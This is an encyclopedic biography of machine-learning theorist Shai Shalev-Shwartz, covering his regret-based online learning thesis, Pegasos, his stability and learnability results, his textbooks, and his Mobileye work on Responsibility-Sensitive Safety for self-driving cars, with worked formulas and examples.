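# Shai Shalev-Shwartz: learning theorist, Hebrew University professor and Mobileye's chief technology officer

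## Who is Shai Shalev-Shwartz, and how was he trained?

Shai Shalev-Shwartz is an Israeli computer scientist who works on machine learning. He is a professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and chief technology officer of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Researchers know him for learning algorithms such as Pegasos, a fast way to train one common kind of classifier, and students know him for the textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*. According to his Mobileye biography, he also co-developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules that a self-driving car must follow so that it never causes an accident. The Hebrew University lists him as a co-author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024.

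### Learning theory, regret and PAC learning

Shalev-Shwartz's field is learning theory, the mathematical study of when a machine can learn from examples and how much data and computation it needs. He trained in the branch called online learning, where the learner works in rounds. In each round it predicts, sees the right answer, incurs a loss based on its error, and updates its rule. For example, a spam filter can learn this way if its user labels each message after the filter classifies it.

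Shalev-Shwartz (2007), in *Online Learning*, his doctoral thesis, mostly makes no statistical assumption about where the questions come from. An opponent may even choose them after studying the learner, as senders of spam do. Such an opponent can wait for each prediction and then declare the opposite correct, so the learner's total loss, taken alone, reveals little about how well it learns. The useful quantity is regret: the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Over T rounds,

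R(T) = Σₜ ℓ(hₜ, (xₜ, yₜ)) − min over h of Σₜ ℓ(h, (xₜ, yₜ))

Here xₜ is the question in round t, yₜ the right answer, hₜ the rule the learner used and ℓ the loss. The minimum is over a class of rules fixed in advance.

A learner might forecast rain or no rain on each of ten days, with a loss of one for each wrong forecast, and be compared with two fixed rules, "always rain" and "never rain". If it rains on three of the ten days, "never rain" errs three times and "always rain" seven. A learner that errs four times has a regret of 4 − 3 = 1, which is its loss minus the loss of the better rule. Theorists want regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

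PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning assumes an easier setting, in which the learner receives a batch of examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution and must return a single rule. That rule should "probably" (with probability at least 1 − δ) be "approximately correct", meaning that its expected loss on a new example is within ε of that of the best rule in the class.

Online learning is harder than PAC learning, as a small example in the thesis shows. The questions are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,024, and the hidden rule answers yes up to some cut-off and no beyond it. In the PAC setting, this is one of the easiest classes to learn, because its VC dimension, the standard measure of how rich a class of rules is, equals 1. But an online opponent can show the middle number, declare the learner wrong, and repeat this in the half that remains, so the learner errs ten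 times before only one cut-off is left. A good online learner still yields a good PAC learner. If a low-regret learner runs on T random examples, the rules it uses along the way have, on average, an expected loss that exceeds the best rule's by at most the regret bound divided by T.

### Education and academic posts

Shalev-Shwartz earned his degrees at the Hebrew University. His 2002 master's thesis, *Robust Temporal and Spectral Modeling for Query by Melody*, was about finding a recording from a sung melody. His old Chicago web page lists a conference paper of the same name and year, written with Shlomo Dubnov, Nir Friedman and Yoram Singer, and a demonstration that he and Singer gave in 2003 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

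Singer later supervised the doctorate. Singer lists himself as an associate professor in Jerusalem from 1999 to 2007 and a scientist at Google from 2005, so he was also working in industry during the last years of supervision. In the acknowledgments, Shalev-Shwartz thanks Singer for teaching him scientific writing, basic tools of analysis and "(hopefully) good taste in choosing problems". He names Yair Censor of Haifa University, who introduced him to optimisation, as a major influence on the thesis. Shalev-Shwartz spent the summer of 2006 as an intern at IBM's research labs. He also thanks seven researchers in the Jerusalem department for courses and advice, listing Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's co-founder, last. The acknowledgments don't mention any closer tie between the two men at that time.

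Shalev-Shwartz's thesis is dated July 2007, and he gives 2007 as the year of his PhD on his current page. His graduation year is 2008 in the Hebrew University's register of research students, most likely because of the usual delay between submitting a thesis and receiving the degree.

He then worked as a research assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago until June 2009. During that time, he and Singer gave a tutorial on online learning at the 2008 International Conference on Machine Learning. They traced the subject to Hannan's work in the 1950s and attributed practitioners' new interest in it to large web applications, such as choosing which advertisement to show. After Chicago, he returned to the Hebrew University as a faculty member. His *Talk Slides* lists two seminars there in December 2009, one on the trade-off between computation and data in learning.

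The dates of his later promotions are less certain. FreeTechBooks, a catalogue of free textbooks, lists him as an associate professor in its author note, *Shai Shalev-Shwartz*. The note accompanies a book entry from February 2016, which would mean he became a full professor later, but such notes are often out of date when they appear. The dates of his time at Google are not public either. Mobileye lists research roles at Google and IBM before he joined the Hebrew University, so he was at Google no later than 2009.

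### The 2007 thesis

When he began his doctorate, online learning had many algorithms and many separate proofs. The oldest algorithm, Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958, answers yes/no questions by drawing a line (or, with more features, a plane) between the two classes. A list of weights describes the line. After a mistake, the Perceptron adds the example to the weights or subtracts it from them. Nick Littlestone's Winnow, from 1988, multiplies the weights instead. Others had already grouped such algorithms into families, but the proofs still generally measured progress by how much closer an update brought the learner to some good competing rule, and the meaning of "closer" varied from proof to proof. Shalev-Shwartz replaced these measures with a single one.

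The argument begins by rearranging the desired bound. Write a rule as a vector of weights w, and the loss in round t as a convex (bowl-shaped) function gₜ(w). Let f(u) measure the complexity of a competing rule u. A regret bound promises that the learner's total loss is at most the loss of u plus a penalty, whatever u may be. If that holds for every u, it holds for the one that makes the right-hand side smallest:

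Σₜ gₜ(wₜ) − cL ≤ min over u of [ c·f(u) + Σₜ gₜ(u) ]

The constant L depends on how steep the losses are, and c is the square root of T. The learner's loss minus cL is a lower bound on the answer to a minimisation problem. Nobody can solve that problem before the last round, because it includes all the losses.

In convex optimisation, duality is a standard way to bound a minimum from below without finding it. Each minimisation problem, the primal, has a corresponding maximisation problem, the dual. By weak duality, no value of the dual exceeds the minimum of the primal, so any dual value one can compute is a lower bound. The dual here has one variable per round. If the variables for future rounds stay at zero, the dual's value does not depend on losses that have yet to arrive, so the learner can work on it during the game.

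In each round, the learner computes its weights wₜ from the current dual variables, predicts, and incurs the loss gₜ(wₜ). It then changes the dual variables so that the dual objective rises at least as much as it would if the learner only set the newest variable to λₜ, a slope of gₜ at wₜ. The central lemma of the thesis shows that this rise is at least the loss minus a correction of ‖λₜ‖²/2c. The dual objective therefore rises a lot in rounds with a large loss, and this rise is the new measure of progress.

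Adding up the rounds finishes the proof. The dual starts at zero or above, so its final value is at least the learner's total loss minus the corrections. By weak duality the same final value is at most c·f(u) + Σₜ gₜ(u), for any u. Hence

regret against u ≤ c·f(u) + (1/2c) Σₜ ‖λₜ‖²

If the slopes are bounded and c grows like √T, the bound also grows like √T. A hundred times as many rounds then means ten times the regret, or a tenth as much per round. In general, no algorithm can improve on this rate. If coin flips decide the sign of each round's loss, the learner's expected total loss is zero at best, while the best choice in hindsight gains from whichever side came up more often. Over 10,000 rounds, the gap between them averages about 80. When the losses curve more sharply (are "strongly convex"), a different algorithm in the thesis reduces regret to the order of log T, generalising a result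 that Elad Hazan and colleagues published in 2006.

To derive a particular algorithm from this template, one chooses the complexity function f, the loss, and how aggressively to increase the dual objective. For the Perceptron, a plain count of mistakes is unsuitable as the loss because it is not convex. If an opponent always declares the opposite answer correct, a deterministic learner errs in all T rounds, while the better of two constant answers errs in at most half. Shalev-Shwartz therefore uses the hinge loss, which is convex, is at least one for every mistake, and also penalizes correct answers with too small a margin.

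The template becomes the Perceptron when f is half the squared length of the weight vector and the weights change only after mistakes. Its mistake bound matches the best one already known. For instance, if some rule u has no hinge loss on the examples, the Perceptron makes at most X²‖u‖² mistakes, where X is the length of the longest example on which it erred. The template becomes Winnow when f is relative entropy, which measures how far the weights are from uniform. On problems where only a few features matter, Winnow's bound grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while the Perceptron's grows with the number itself. The same analysis covers AdaBoost, which combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, even though boosting is not online learning.

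The thesis gave a new proof for the Perceptron but did not improve its guarantee. Its practical benefit was to show that any update that increases the dual objective by more than the required minimum keeps the same guarantee, which allows more aggressive algorithms.

### Student papers with Singer's group

Singer's students had already built one such family, the Passive-Aggressive algorithms. These leave the rule unchanged when it is right by a sufficient margin, and otherwise change it just enough to get the current example right. Koby Crammer, Ofer Dekel, Shalev-Shwartz and Singer presented them at NIPS in 2003, and a longer journal version followed in 2006 with Joseph Keshet as an additional author. In the thesis's terms, a Passive-Aggressive step moves along the slope of the loss by the amount that raises the dual most.

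The Forgetron addresses a different problem, memory use. A kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are, lets the Perceptron draw curved boundaries, but the algorithm must then store every example it gets wrong and compare each new one with all of them. *The Forgetron*, by Dekel, Shalev-Shwartz and Singer, limits the store to B examples. When the algorithm makes a mistake and the store is full, it adds the new example, shrinks the weights of all the stored examples, and drops the oldest, which by then has little influence on predictions. Shrinking the weights too much would also harm predictions, so the Forgetron shrinks them as little as it can while keeping the damage from removals within a fixed fraction of the number of mistakes it makes.

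No algorithm with such a budget can compete with every possible rule. If an opponent has B + 1 mutually perpendicular examples and the learner stores at most B, one is always missing from the store, and the learner can be wrong on it each time. Dekel and colleagues therefore limited the comparison to rules below a certain size and proved a mistake bound twice that of the ordinary Perceptron. An earlier budget method by Crammer, Jaz Kandola and Singer had worked fairly well in practice but had no guarantee. Shalev-Shwartz lists an "Outstanding student paper award" for the 2005 conference version.

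### Sorting email, aligning speech and music

The last part of the thesis applies the framework to two practical problems. For email, Shalev-Shwartz used messages from seven users in the Enron collection, and the learner ranked each user's own folders by how well they suited an incoming message. He compared six algorithms, pairing two complexity functions, squared length and entropy, with three methods of raising the dual. Squared length with the middle method gives the Passive-Aggressive algorithm. For every user, raising the dual more led to fewer mistakes, and entropy did better than squared length. For a user with 101 folders, the error figure (evidently mistakes per hundred messages) fell from 58.5 with the simplest method to 47.1 with the best. The measured errors fell in the same order as the theory's upper bounds on mistakes. This gives the framework some support, because upper bounds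 alone don't guarantee that order.

The other problem was alignment, which means finding when each speech sound or note in a recording starts, given their sequence. Here he directly applied the conversion from online to PAC learning by running the online learner through a training set and keeping its last set of weights. On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech, the method placed 92.3 per cent of boundaries within 20 milliseconds, against 88.8 per cent for an older system by Brugnara and colleagues. On the smaller core test set, it scored 92.1 per cent, about level with the best published figure of 92.57 per cent. The method worked as well with 50 training utterances as with 3,193.

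For music he used twelve piano pieces, training on eleven and testing on the one left out. His algorithm's average error was 14.4 milliseconds, compared with 30.3 for the best of four versions of a rival method based on hidden Markov models, which describe how a signal moves between unseen states. Shalev-Shwartz writes that his algorithm did better in all the experiments, but the results table shows an exception on the sixth piece, where the simplest version of the rival method had an error 1.2 milliseconds lower.

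## What are his main results and books in machine learning?

Shalev-Shwartz's best-known algorithm, Pegasos, came directly out of the online learning in his thesis. It trains a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. SVMs were among the most popular classifiers in the mid-2000s, but the usual programs for training them slowed down badly as the training set grew. In *Pegasos* (2007), Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Srebro trained an SVM on 800,000 Reuters news stories in less than five seconds. Nathan Srebro, who worked at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, became a regular collaborator.

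### Pegasos

Training an SVM means finding the weights w that minimise

(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/m) Σ max{0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩}

Here m is the number of training examples, x the features of an example and y its label, +1 or −1. The classifier predicts the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the weighted sum of the features. The first term penalises long weight vectors, which correspond to narrow margins. The second term is the average hinge loss, and λ sets the balance between them.

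Pegasos starts with all weights at zero. In step t it picks one training example at random and takes a step of size 1/(λt) down the slope of the objective for that example alone:

w ← (1 − 1/t)w + (1/(λt))yx, if y⟨w, x⟩ < 1

w ← (1 − 1/t)w, otherwise

Suppose λ = 0.5 and the first example is (1, 2) with the label +1. The step size is 1/(0.5 × 1) = 2. The weights start at zero, so y⟨w, x⟩ = 0, which is below 1, and the update gives 0 × (0, 0) + 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4). The second example is (2, 0) with the label −1, and the step size is now 1. The weighted sum is 4, so the classifier gets this example wrong, and the update gives ½ × (2, 4) − (2, 0) = (−1, 2).

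These weights classify both examples correctly with room to spare, but they are larger than necessary. If the training set contains only these two examples, the next two steps just shrink the weights, first to (−0.67, 1.33) and then to (−0.5, 1), whichever example is picked. The exact minimum is at (−0.5, 0.75).

The number of steps does not depend on m because the proof is a regret bound. Let fₜ be the objective with only the example from step t in its loss term, G a bound on the steepness of fₜ, and u any competing weights. The penalty makes fₜ strongly convex, and a single step then satisfies

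fₜ(wₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ (λ/2)[(t − 1)‖wₜ − u‖² − t‖wₜ₊₁ − u‖²] + G²/(2λt)

With a step size of 1/(λt), the terms in brackets cancel from one step to the next when summed over the rounds. The remainder is at most (G²/2λ)(1 + ln T), the same logarithmic growth as in the thesis's bound for strongly convex losses. Dividing by T gives an average gap of about 1/(λT), ignoring logarithms, which does not depend on m. Since each example is drawn at random from the training set, a similar bound holds with high probability for the full objective.

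Pegasos therefore needs about 1/(λε) steps to come within ε of the minimum. Earlier analyses of such methods gave a number proportional to 1/ε², so ten times the accuracy took a hundred times the steps instead of ten. The guarantee depends on λ, however, so users who lower λ when they get more data will need more steps.

In a longer journal version of *Pegasos*, Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and colleagues dropped a step that had kept the weights inside a ball, after finding a proof that did not need it. They also timed four programs on three data sets, running each until its solution was good enough to guarantee a test error within 10 per cent of the exact SVM's.

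| Data set | Training examples | Pegasos | Dual coordinate ascent | SVM-Perf | LASVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics abstracts | 29,882 | 0.04 s | 0.03 s | 0.1 s | 54 s |
| Reuters news | 781,265 | 0.16 s | 0.36 s | 3.6 s | over 18,000 s |
| Forest cover | 522,911 | 0.32 s | 0.20 s | 4.2 s | 210 s |

LASVM was not designed for linear classifiers, so SVM-Perf is the fairer comparison. Dual coordinate ascent, which improves the solution to the dual problem one example at a time, beat Pegasos on two of the three datasets. Its convergence was poorly understood at the time, and Shalev-Shwartz and Tong Zhang published an analysis of it in 2013. Pegasos also loses its main advantage when it uses a non-linear kernel to learn curved boundaries. A step may then have to compare the new example with every training example, so the run-time again grows with the size of the training set.

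### More data, less computing time

Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro (2008), in *SVM Optimization*, asked whether having more training examples could reduce the time a program needs to reach a given error rate. If a program can reach an error rate of 5 per cent in an hour with a thousand examples, someone with ten thousand can match that time by ignoring nine thousand of them, but using them might make training faster. The paper won a best-paper award at the 2008 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

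They split a classifier's error into three parts. Approximation error remains even for the best rule that the penalty allows. Estimation error arises because the training set is only a sample, and optimisation error because the program stops before it reaches the exact minimum. More data reduces the estimation error, so the program can stop earlier and still reach the same total. For Pegasos, the time needed is roughly

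d / (ε/‖w₀‖ − c/√m)²

where w₀ is some good rule, ε the permitted excess over its loss, d the number of non-zero features per example and c a constant. Let m₀ be the training-set size at which the bracket reaches zero, so that no amount of computing would be enough. With 1.44 times m₀, the formula gives 36 times the run-time that unlimited data would allow. With four times m₀ it gives four times that run-time, and with a hundred times m₀ only 1.2 times.

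The formula comes from upper bounds, so it could not prove that real run-times fall with more data. Shalev-Shwartz and Srebro therefore measured them on the Reuters and forest data. When the training set was near the minimum size, adding 10 to 20 per cent more data cut the run-time by a factor of about five. On the forest data, using four times as many examples cut it by a factor of ten. An older program, SVM-Light, took longer with more data. Its run-time on the Reuters data rose from 1,371 seconds with 330,000 examples to 4.4 hours with 700,000. One weakness is that they used the test data to help choose λ, which they admit is "slightly cheating", though they did so for every size of training set.

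They knew of no SVM method that needed only a single pass over the data. Three years later, in *Beating SGD*, Hazan, Koren and Srebro (2011) presented an SVM method whose run-time is smaller than the size of the training set needed for learning.

### Learning without uniform convergence

Both SVM papers assume that a classifier with a low regularised training loss will also do well on new examples. For classification, the standard justification is uniform convergence, which means that with enough data, the training losses of all rules in the class are simultaneously close to their expected losses, so it is safe to pick the rule with the lowest training loss. Uniform convergence is also necessary for learning in classification and regression, so a problem that lacks it is not learnable.

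In 2009, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues showed in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting* that this equivalence does not hold for more general problems. In their example, a rule is a point w in a ball of radius 1 with infinitely many coordinates. Each training example makes a random half of the coordinates visible, and the loss is essentially the size of the visible part of w. A second, tiny term in the loss shrinks as the coordinates move towards 1. The best choice of w is close to the origin, where the expected loss is at most 0.01.

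A finite training set almost surely leaves some coordinate invisible in every example, because there are infinitely many coordinates. Raising that coordinate lowers the training loss slightly, through the tiny reward, so minimising the training loss pushes w to the edge of the ball. On new examples that coordinate is visible half the time, and the expected loss is at least 0.5 however large the training set. But the problem is still learnable if one adds a penalty of (20/√m)‖w‖² to the training loss, much like the penalty in an SVM. Raising the invisible coordinate then increases the penalty, and the expected loss approaches the best possible.

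What the penalty adds is stability. To measure it, one deletes a training example zᵢ, trains again, and compares the two rules' losses on zᵢ. The version that matters most here averages over examples and random training sets:

|(1/m) Σᵢ E[f(A(S without zᵢ), zᵢ) − f(A(S), zᵢ)]| → 0 as m grows

where A(S) is the rule learned from the training set S and f is the loss. The main theorem says that a problem is learnable if and only if some learning method is stable in this sense and comes ever closer to minimising the training loss, whatever distribution the data come from.

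The rule trained without zᵢ can be fairly tested on zᵢ. If including zᵢ makes little difference on average, the training loss is also a fair test, so a method that nearly minimises it must do nearly as well as possible on new data. For the converse, any method that learns can be trained on only the first √m examples. It still learns, but more slowly, and the unused examples act as a test set, which keeps its loss on the whole sample close to its expected loss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that such a method must also be stable and nearly minimise the training loss.

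The theorem gives little help in finding the method. In the journal version, *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (2010), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues describe a randomised procedure that learns every learnable problem, but they call it "highly impractical". Stability itself is much more usable, and theorists still study the guarantees it provides. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (2026), for example, concerns how far a stable algorithm's training loss can stray from its expected loss with high probability, and cites the 2010 paper for applications.

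Burla and Livni's *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) removed two weaknesses of the counterexample. When written with finitely many coordinates, the original needed a number exponential in the size of the training set. It also required exact minimisation, because some solutions very close to the minimum worked well. The new problem has only 6m coordinates for m training examples, and at least half the time, every solution within about m^(−3/2) of the minimum does badly on new data. Ordinary gradient descent also fails on such a problem if it runs for long enough. The result is relevant to modern models, which often have more parameters than training examples, but it concerns a specially built convex problem and not neural networks.

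### Learning online when no rule is perfect

For online learning, Nick Littlestone had answered the corresponding question in 1988 for the case where some rule in the class is always right. His measure, now called the Littlestone dimension, uses a tree of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question. The dimension d is the depth of the largest complete tree for which every path of answers fits some rule in the class. An opponent who asks the questions in that tree can declare the learner wrong every time, forcing d mistakes. For the thesis's cut-off rules on the numbers up to 1,024, d is 10.

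Littlestone also gave an algorithm that never makes more than d mistakes. At each step, it splits the rules that fit all the answers so far into those that give "yes" and those that give "no", and predicts the answer whose group has the larger dimension. Each mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one.

Real data seldom fit any rule perfectly. *Agnostic Online Learning* (2009), by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, dropped the assumption that they do and showed that the same dimension, d, still determines what is learnable. The learner may randomise, and the opponent must fix each answer before seeing the prediction. Over T rounds, the best achievable regret lies between a constant times √(dT) and √(½dT ln T). For a class of dimension 10 and 10,000 rounds, the upper bound is about 679 extra mistakes.

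The upper bound comes from running many copies of Littlestone's algorithm. Each copy updates only in its own set of at most d rounds, and there is one copy for every such set. One of the copies will have made the same predictions as the best rule in every round. The learner follows a weighted mixture of the copies, and the regret of such mixtures grows only with the logarithm of their number, which is about d ln T here. For the lower bound, the opponent asks each question on a path through the tree T/d times and flips a coin for every answer. The best rule in hindsight gains about √(T/d) on each of the d questions, which adds up to √(dT).

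Random errors do much less harm than errors chosen by an opponent. If each answer is wrong with a probability of at most γ < ½, and the class has a finite number N of rules, the learner's expected number of mistakes, measured against the true answers, is at most ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1 − γ))). For the 1,024 cut-offs and γ = 0.25, this bound is about 52 mistakes however long the game lasts, even though the learner could receive some 2,500 wrong answers over 10,000 rounds.

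The gap between the two regret bounds, a factor of √(ln T), remained open for twelve years, until Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021) proved in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* that the optimal regret is of order √(dT). They also connected the Littlestone dimension to sampling. If an opponent chooses each item in a stream after seeing which earlier items entered the sample, a random sample can still represent the stream for every set in a class at once, but only when the class is learnable online.

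Extending the result from yes/no questions to questions with many possible answers took longer. Shalev-Shwartz also helped start that work, with Amit Daniely and others, but their regret bound grew with the number of possible answers. Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026) proved in *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces* that √(dT) is optimal even with infinitely many possible answers. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the 2009 theory to language models, treated as predictors that generate M intermediate symbols before answering, and gives a regret bound that grows only with the square root of log M.

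### The monograph and the textbook

Shalev-Shwartz's *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, published in 2012, is a survey of about 90 pages for graduate students and researchers. It presents the field more simply than his thesis did, starting from the obvious strategy of picking whatever would have had the lowest total loss so far, and then repairing it. In an early example, the learner picks a number w between −1 and 1 and incurs a loss of z × w, where z is −0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and −1. After the first round, the strategy always picks the wrong end of the range and incurs a loss of 1 each time, while always picking 0 would incur no loss. Adding a penalty on w² keeps the choices near 0, and with the right strength the regret over T rounds grows only like √T. As in the thesis, different penalties yield different algorithms. Later chapters cover learners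 that see only the loss from their own choice, and how to turn online learners into PAC learners.

The 2014 textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning*, has a much wider readership. He wrote it with Ben-David, based on courses they taught in Jerusalem and at the University of Waterloo. It is for advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students in computer science, mathematics, statistics and engineering. The book opens by introducing PAC learning through the example of a learner who must judge from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. It then covers the VC dimension, followed by the main algorithms, including boosting, SVMs, decision trees and stochastic gradient descent, and analyses each one. The last part contains harder proofs for graduate courses. The chapter on regularisation includes the stability results of 2009.

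Thousands of works cite the textbook. Cambridge University Press sells it, and the authors offer a free copy online for personal use. Its main gap today is deep learning, because it has only one chapter on neural networks, written before the models that now dominate the field.

### The limits of deep learning

His later research took up that subject, often by looking for simple problems on which neural networks fail. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), written with Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah, traces such failures to uninformative gradients, a weak signal relative to the noise, bad conditioning (a loss much steeper in some directions than in others) and flat activation functions. The clearest case is parity, in which the input is a string of d bits and the label shows whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. There are 2^d possible subsets, over a billion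 for 30 bits, and the gradient is almost identical for nearly all of them, so it gives almost no information about which one is right. A computer can still find the subset quickly from the same data by solving linear equations.

*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019), a paper from his group, describes a family of distributions on which a gradient-based method that trains one layer at a time learns functions that shallow networks cannot express efficiently. The parity result still holds for networks trained only on inputs and final answers. But Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2022 that a network can learn parity if its training data include the intermediate results. This is one reason step-by-step reasoning helps language models.

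### Honours

Shalev-Shwartz has published more than 100 papers according to some official biographies and more than 200 according to others, presumably because the biographies date from different years. *Pegasos* received an honourable mention for the ICML Test of Time Award in 2017, ten years after it appeared, according to a bibliography entry for Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and colleagues (2011). In 2020 he won the Michael Bruno Award, an Israeli prize for outstanding researchers.

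## How did he become Mobileye's chief technology officer, and what has he done there?

Mobileye's chips and software help human drivers, for example by braking automatically before a collision. The company is also developing systems that need no driver. Amnon Shashua, a computer-vision researcher, co-founded Mobileye in 1999 and has been its chief executive since 2017.

Shalev-Shwartz joined Mobileye on 2 August 2010, according to the company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Stockholders’ Meeting* (2026), about a year after he returned from Chicago to the department where Shashua taught. Intel bought Mobileye in 2017 and took it off the stock market, then listed it again in 2022 while keeping control. According to Fintool, an investor data website, he was a Senior Fellow at Intel between those years and became Mobileye's chief technology officer in 2018. The 2018 date is plausible, since he was still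 vice-president of technology in 2017, but it comes from a secondary source. Mobileye listed him as chief technology officer in a filing for a 2023 share offering.

He now leads software and algorithm development for driver assistance, self-driving systems and the maps they use. Mobileye credits him with a central part in designing the AI that runs on its EyeQ chips, which are in about 230 million vehicles. The company paid him $10.7 million in 2025, including $9.9 million in shares, making him the second-highest-paid of the five executives whose pay it disclosed.

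### Why test driving cannot prove safety

His best-known work at the company is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, began with the difficulty of proving that a self-driving car is safe. In the United States, an hour of human driving carries about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident. They doubted that society would accept machines only as safe as people, so they set a target a thousand times stricter, one fatality per billion hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, testing for that rate takes about 30 billion miles.

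Even that distance would not be enough. A car that causes one fatal accident per billion hours on average has about a 37 per cent chance of driving a billion hours without causing any, so a clean record of that length can't distinguish it from a car that never causes one. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below the target, testers would need about three times the distance, or 90 billion miles, with no fatal accident.

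They would also have to start again after every change to the planning software. Other drivers react to what the car does, so recordings of the old version can't show how people would respond to the new one. Simulation has the same weakness. A simulator that predicts one program's accident rate perfectly might still not show that a revised program occasionally confuses human drivers with a strange move, because nobody modelled their reaction to it. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors also rejected fixed lists of test scenarios, because engineers can tune a car to pass them. They rejected counts of how often a safety driver has to intervene as well, because a company can keep that number low by testing on empty roads.

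The argument is strongest against trying to certify an extremely low death rate before cars go on sale. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the operator of a large fleet can compare its injury rate with that of human drivers after far fewer miles.

### The safe following distance

RSS instead sets rules for the car's decisions and proves what follows from them. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors based it on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They turned five common-sense rules into mathematics:

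- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on your right of way.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid any accident you can, provided you don't cause another.

For two cars travelling the same way in a single lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. After that it brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B. If the formula gives a negative number, the required gap is zero.

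Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s².

| Term | Meaning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| vρ | Rear car's travel at its current speed before it brakes | 12.5 m |
| ½aρ² | Extra travel if it accelerates during that time | 0.4 m |
| (v + aρ)²/(2b) | Its braking distance from 26.5 m/s | 87.8 m |
| u²/(2B) | Front car's braking distance, subtracted | 39.1 m |
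| d | Required gap | 61.6 m |

At that speed, 61.6 metres is a gap of about two and a half seconds. The formula compares only the points where the two cars stop, and the proof shows why that is enough. The front car brakes harder than the rear one, so once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or at the end.

Most of the 61.6 metres comes from the difference in braking. If the rear car could also be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², it would need only 17.7 metres. With the original braking difference but a response time of 1.5 seconds instead of 0.5, it would need 110.6 metres.

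RSS also specifies what the rear car must do when the gap becomes too small, for instance because another car slows down. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. Then it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay put until the gap is safe.

The proof that a car following the rule never hits the car in front is by induction. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe. If the gap later becomes unsafe, the distance at that moment is still just enough for the required response, so the cars don't collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car stops. The same argument then applies to the next unsafe moment, and so on for the whole journey. The car can follow the rule without predicting traffic far ahead, because it only has to check the current gap and respond correctly.

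When many vehicles are nearby, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each one and obeys the strictest. This works because the rules avoid conflicting demands. If the car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Engineers would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes much more computation and a different kind of proof.

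The same paper extends the rules to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden areas. If two cars are heading towards each other in one lane, both must brake, and the one going the wrong way must brake harder.

The paper's other main proposal is to plan manoeuvres in the terms a driving instructor would use, such as "overtake that car on your left", instead of in exact distances and accelerations. The car then has to examine at most 10,000 possible paths at any time, however far ahead it plans.

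### What "never causes an accident" means

An RSS car can still be in a fatal crash. On a three-lane motorway, a car in the middle lane may have vehicles on every side, and nothing it does can stop one of them from driving into it. It could avoid that risk only by staying parked. The designers of RSS promise that the car will not be responsible for an accident, as the RSS rules define responsibility. They wanted those rules to match people's ordinary judgement, but a court could still judge a particular crash differently. If every road user followed the rules and stayed within their assumptions, there would be no accidents, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call "utopia".

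The promise also depends on the chosen numbers. Suppose the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The required gap is then 69.4 metres, so a rear car that kept 61.6 metres and braked no harder than required would hit the front car. Raising B makes such cases rarer but lengthens every gap. If B were unlimited, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and would need 100.7 metres in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors accept this trade-off and say regulators should set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

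Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast examined this problem further in 2019. Braking varies with slope, bends and tyre grip, which a car can't always determine for itself, let alone for the vehicle in front. If it assumes the worst about all of them, it needs very large gaps, and in some conditions no gap is enough. They proposed dividing driving conditions into many small categories with separate values for each. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye, so the criticism came partly from inside the parent company.

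Another weakness is perception, since the car can't keep a safe distance from something it hasn't detected. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors proposed using at least two independent sensing systems able to detect any object. If each fails dangerously about once in 32,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a billion hours, which was the target. The researchers estimated that engineers could check the 32,000-hour figure with around 100,000 hours of recorded driving. However, the calculation relies heavily on independence, and heavy rain or an unusual object could plausibly cause both systems to fail. If one in a hundred of one system's failures also affected the other, they would fail together about 300 times as often as the target allows.

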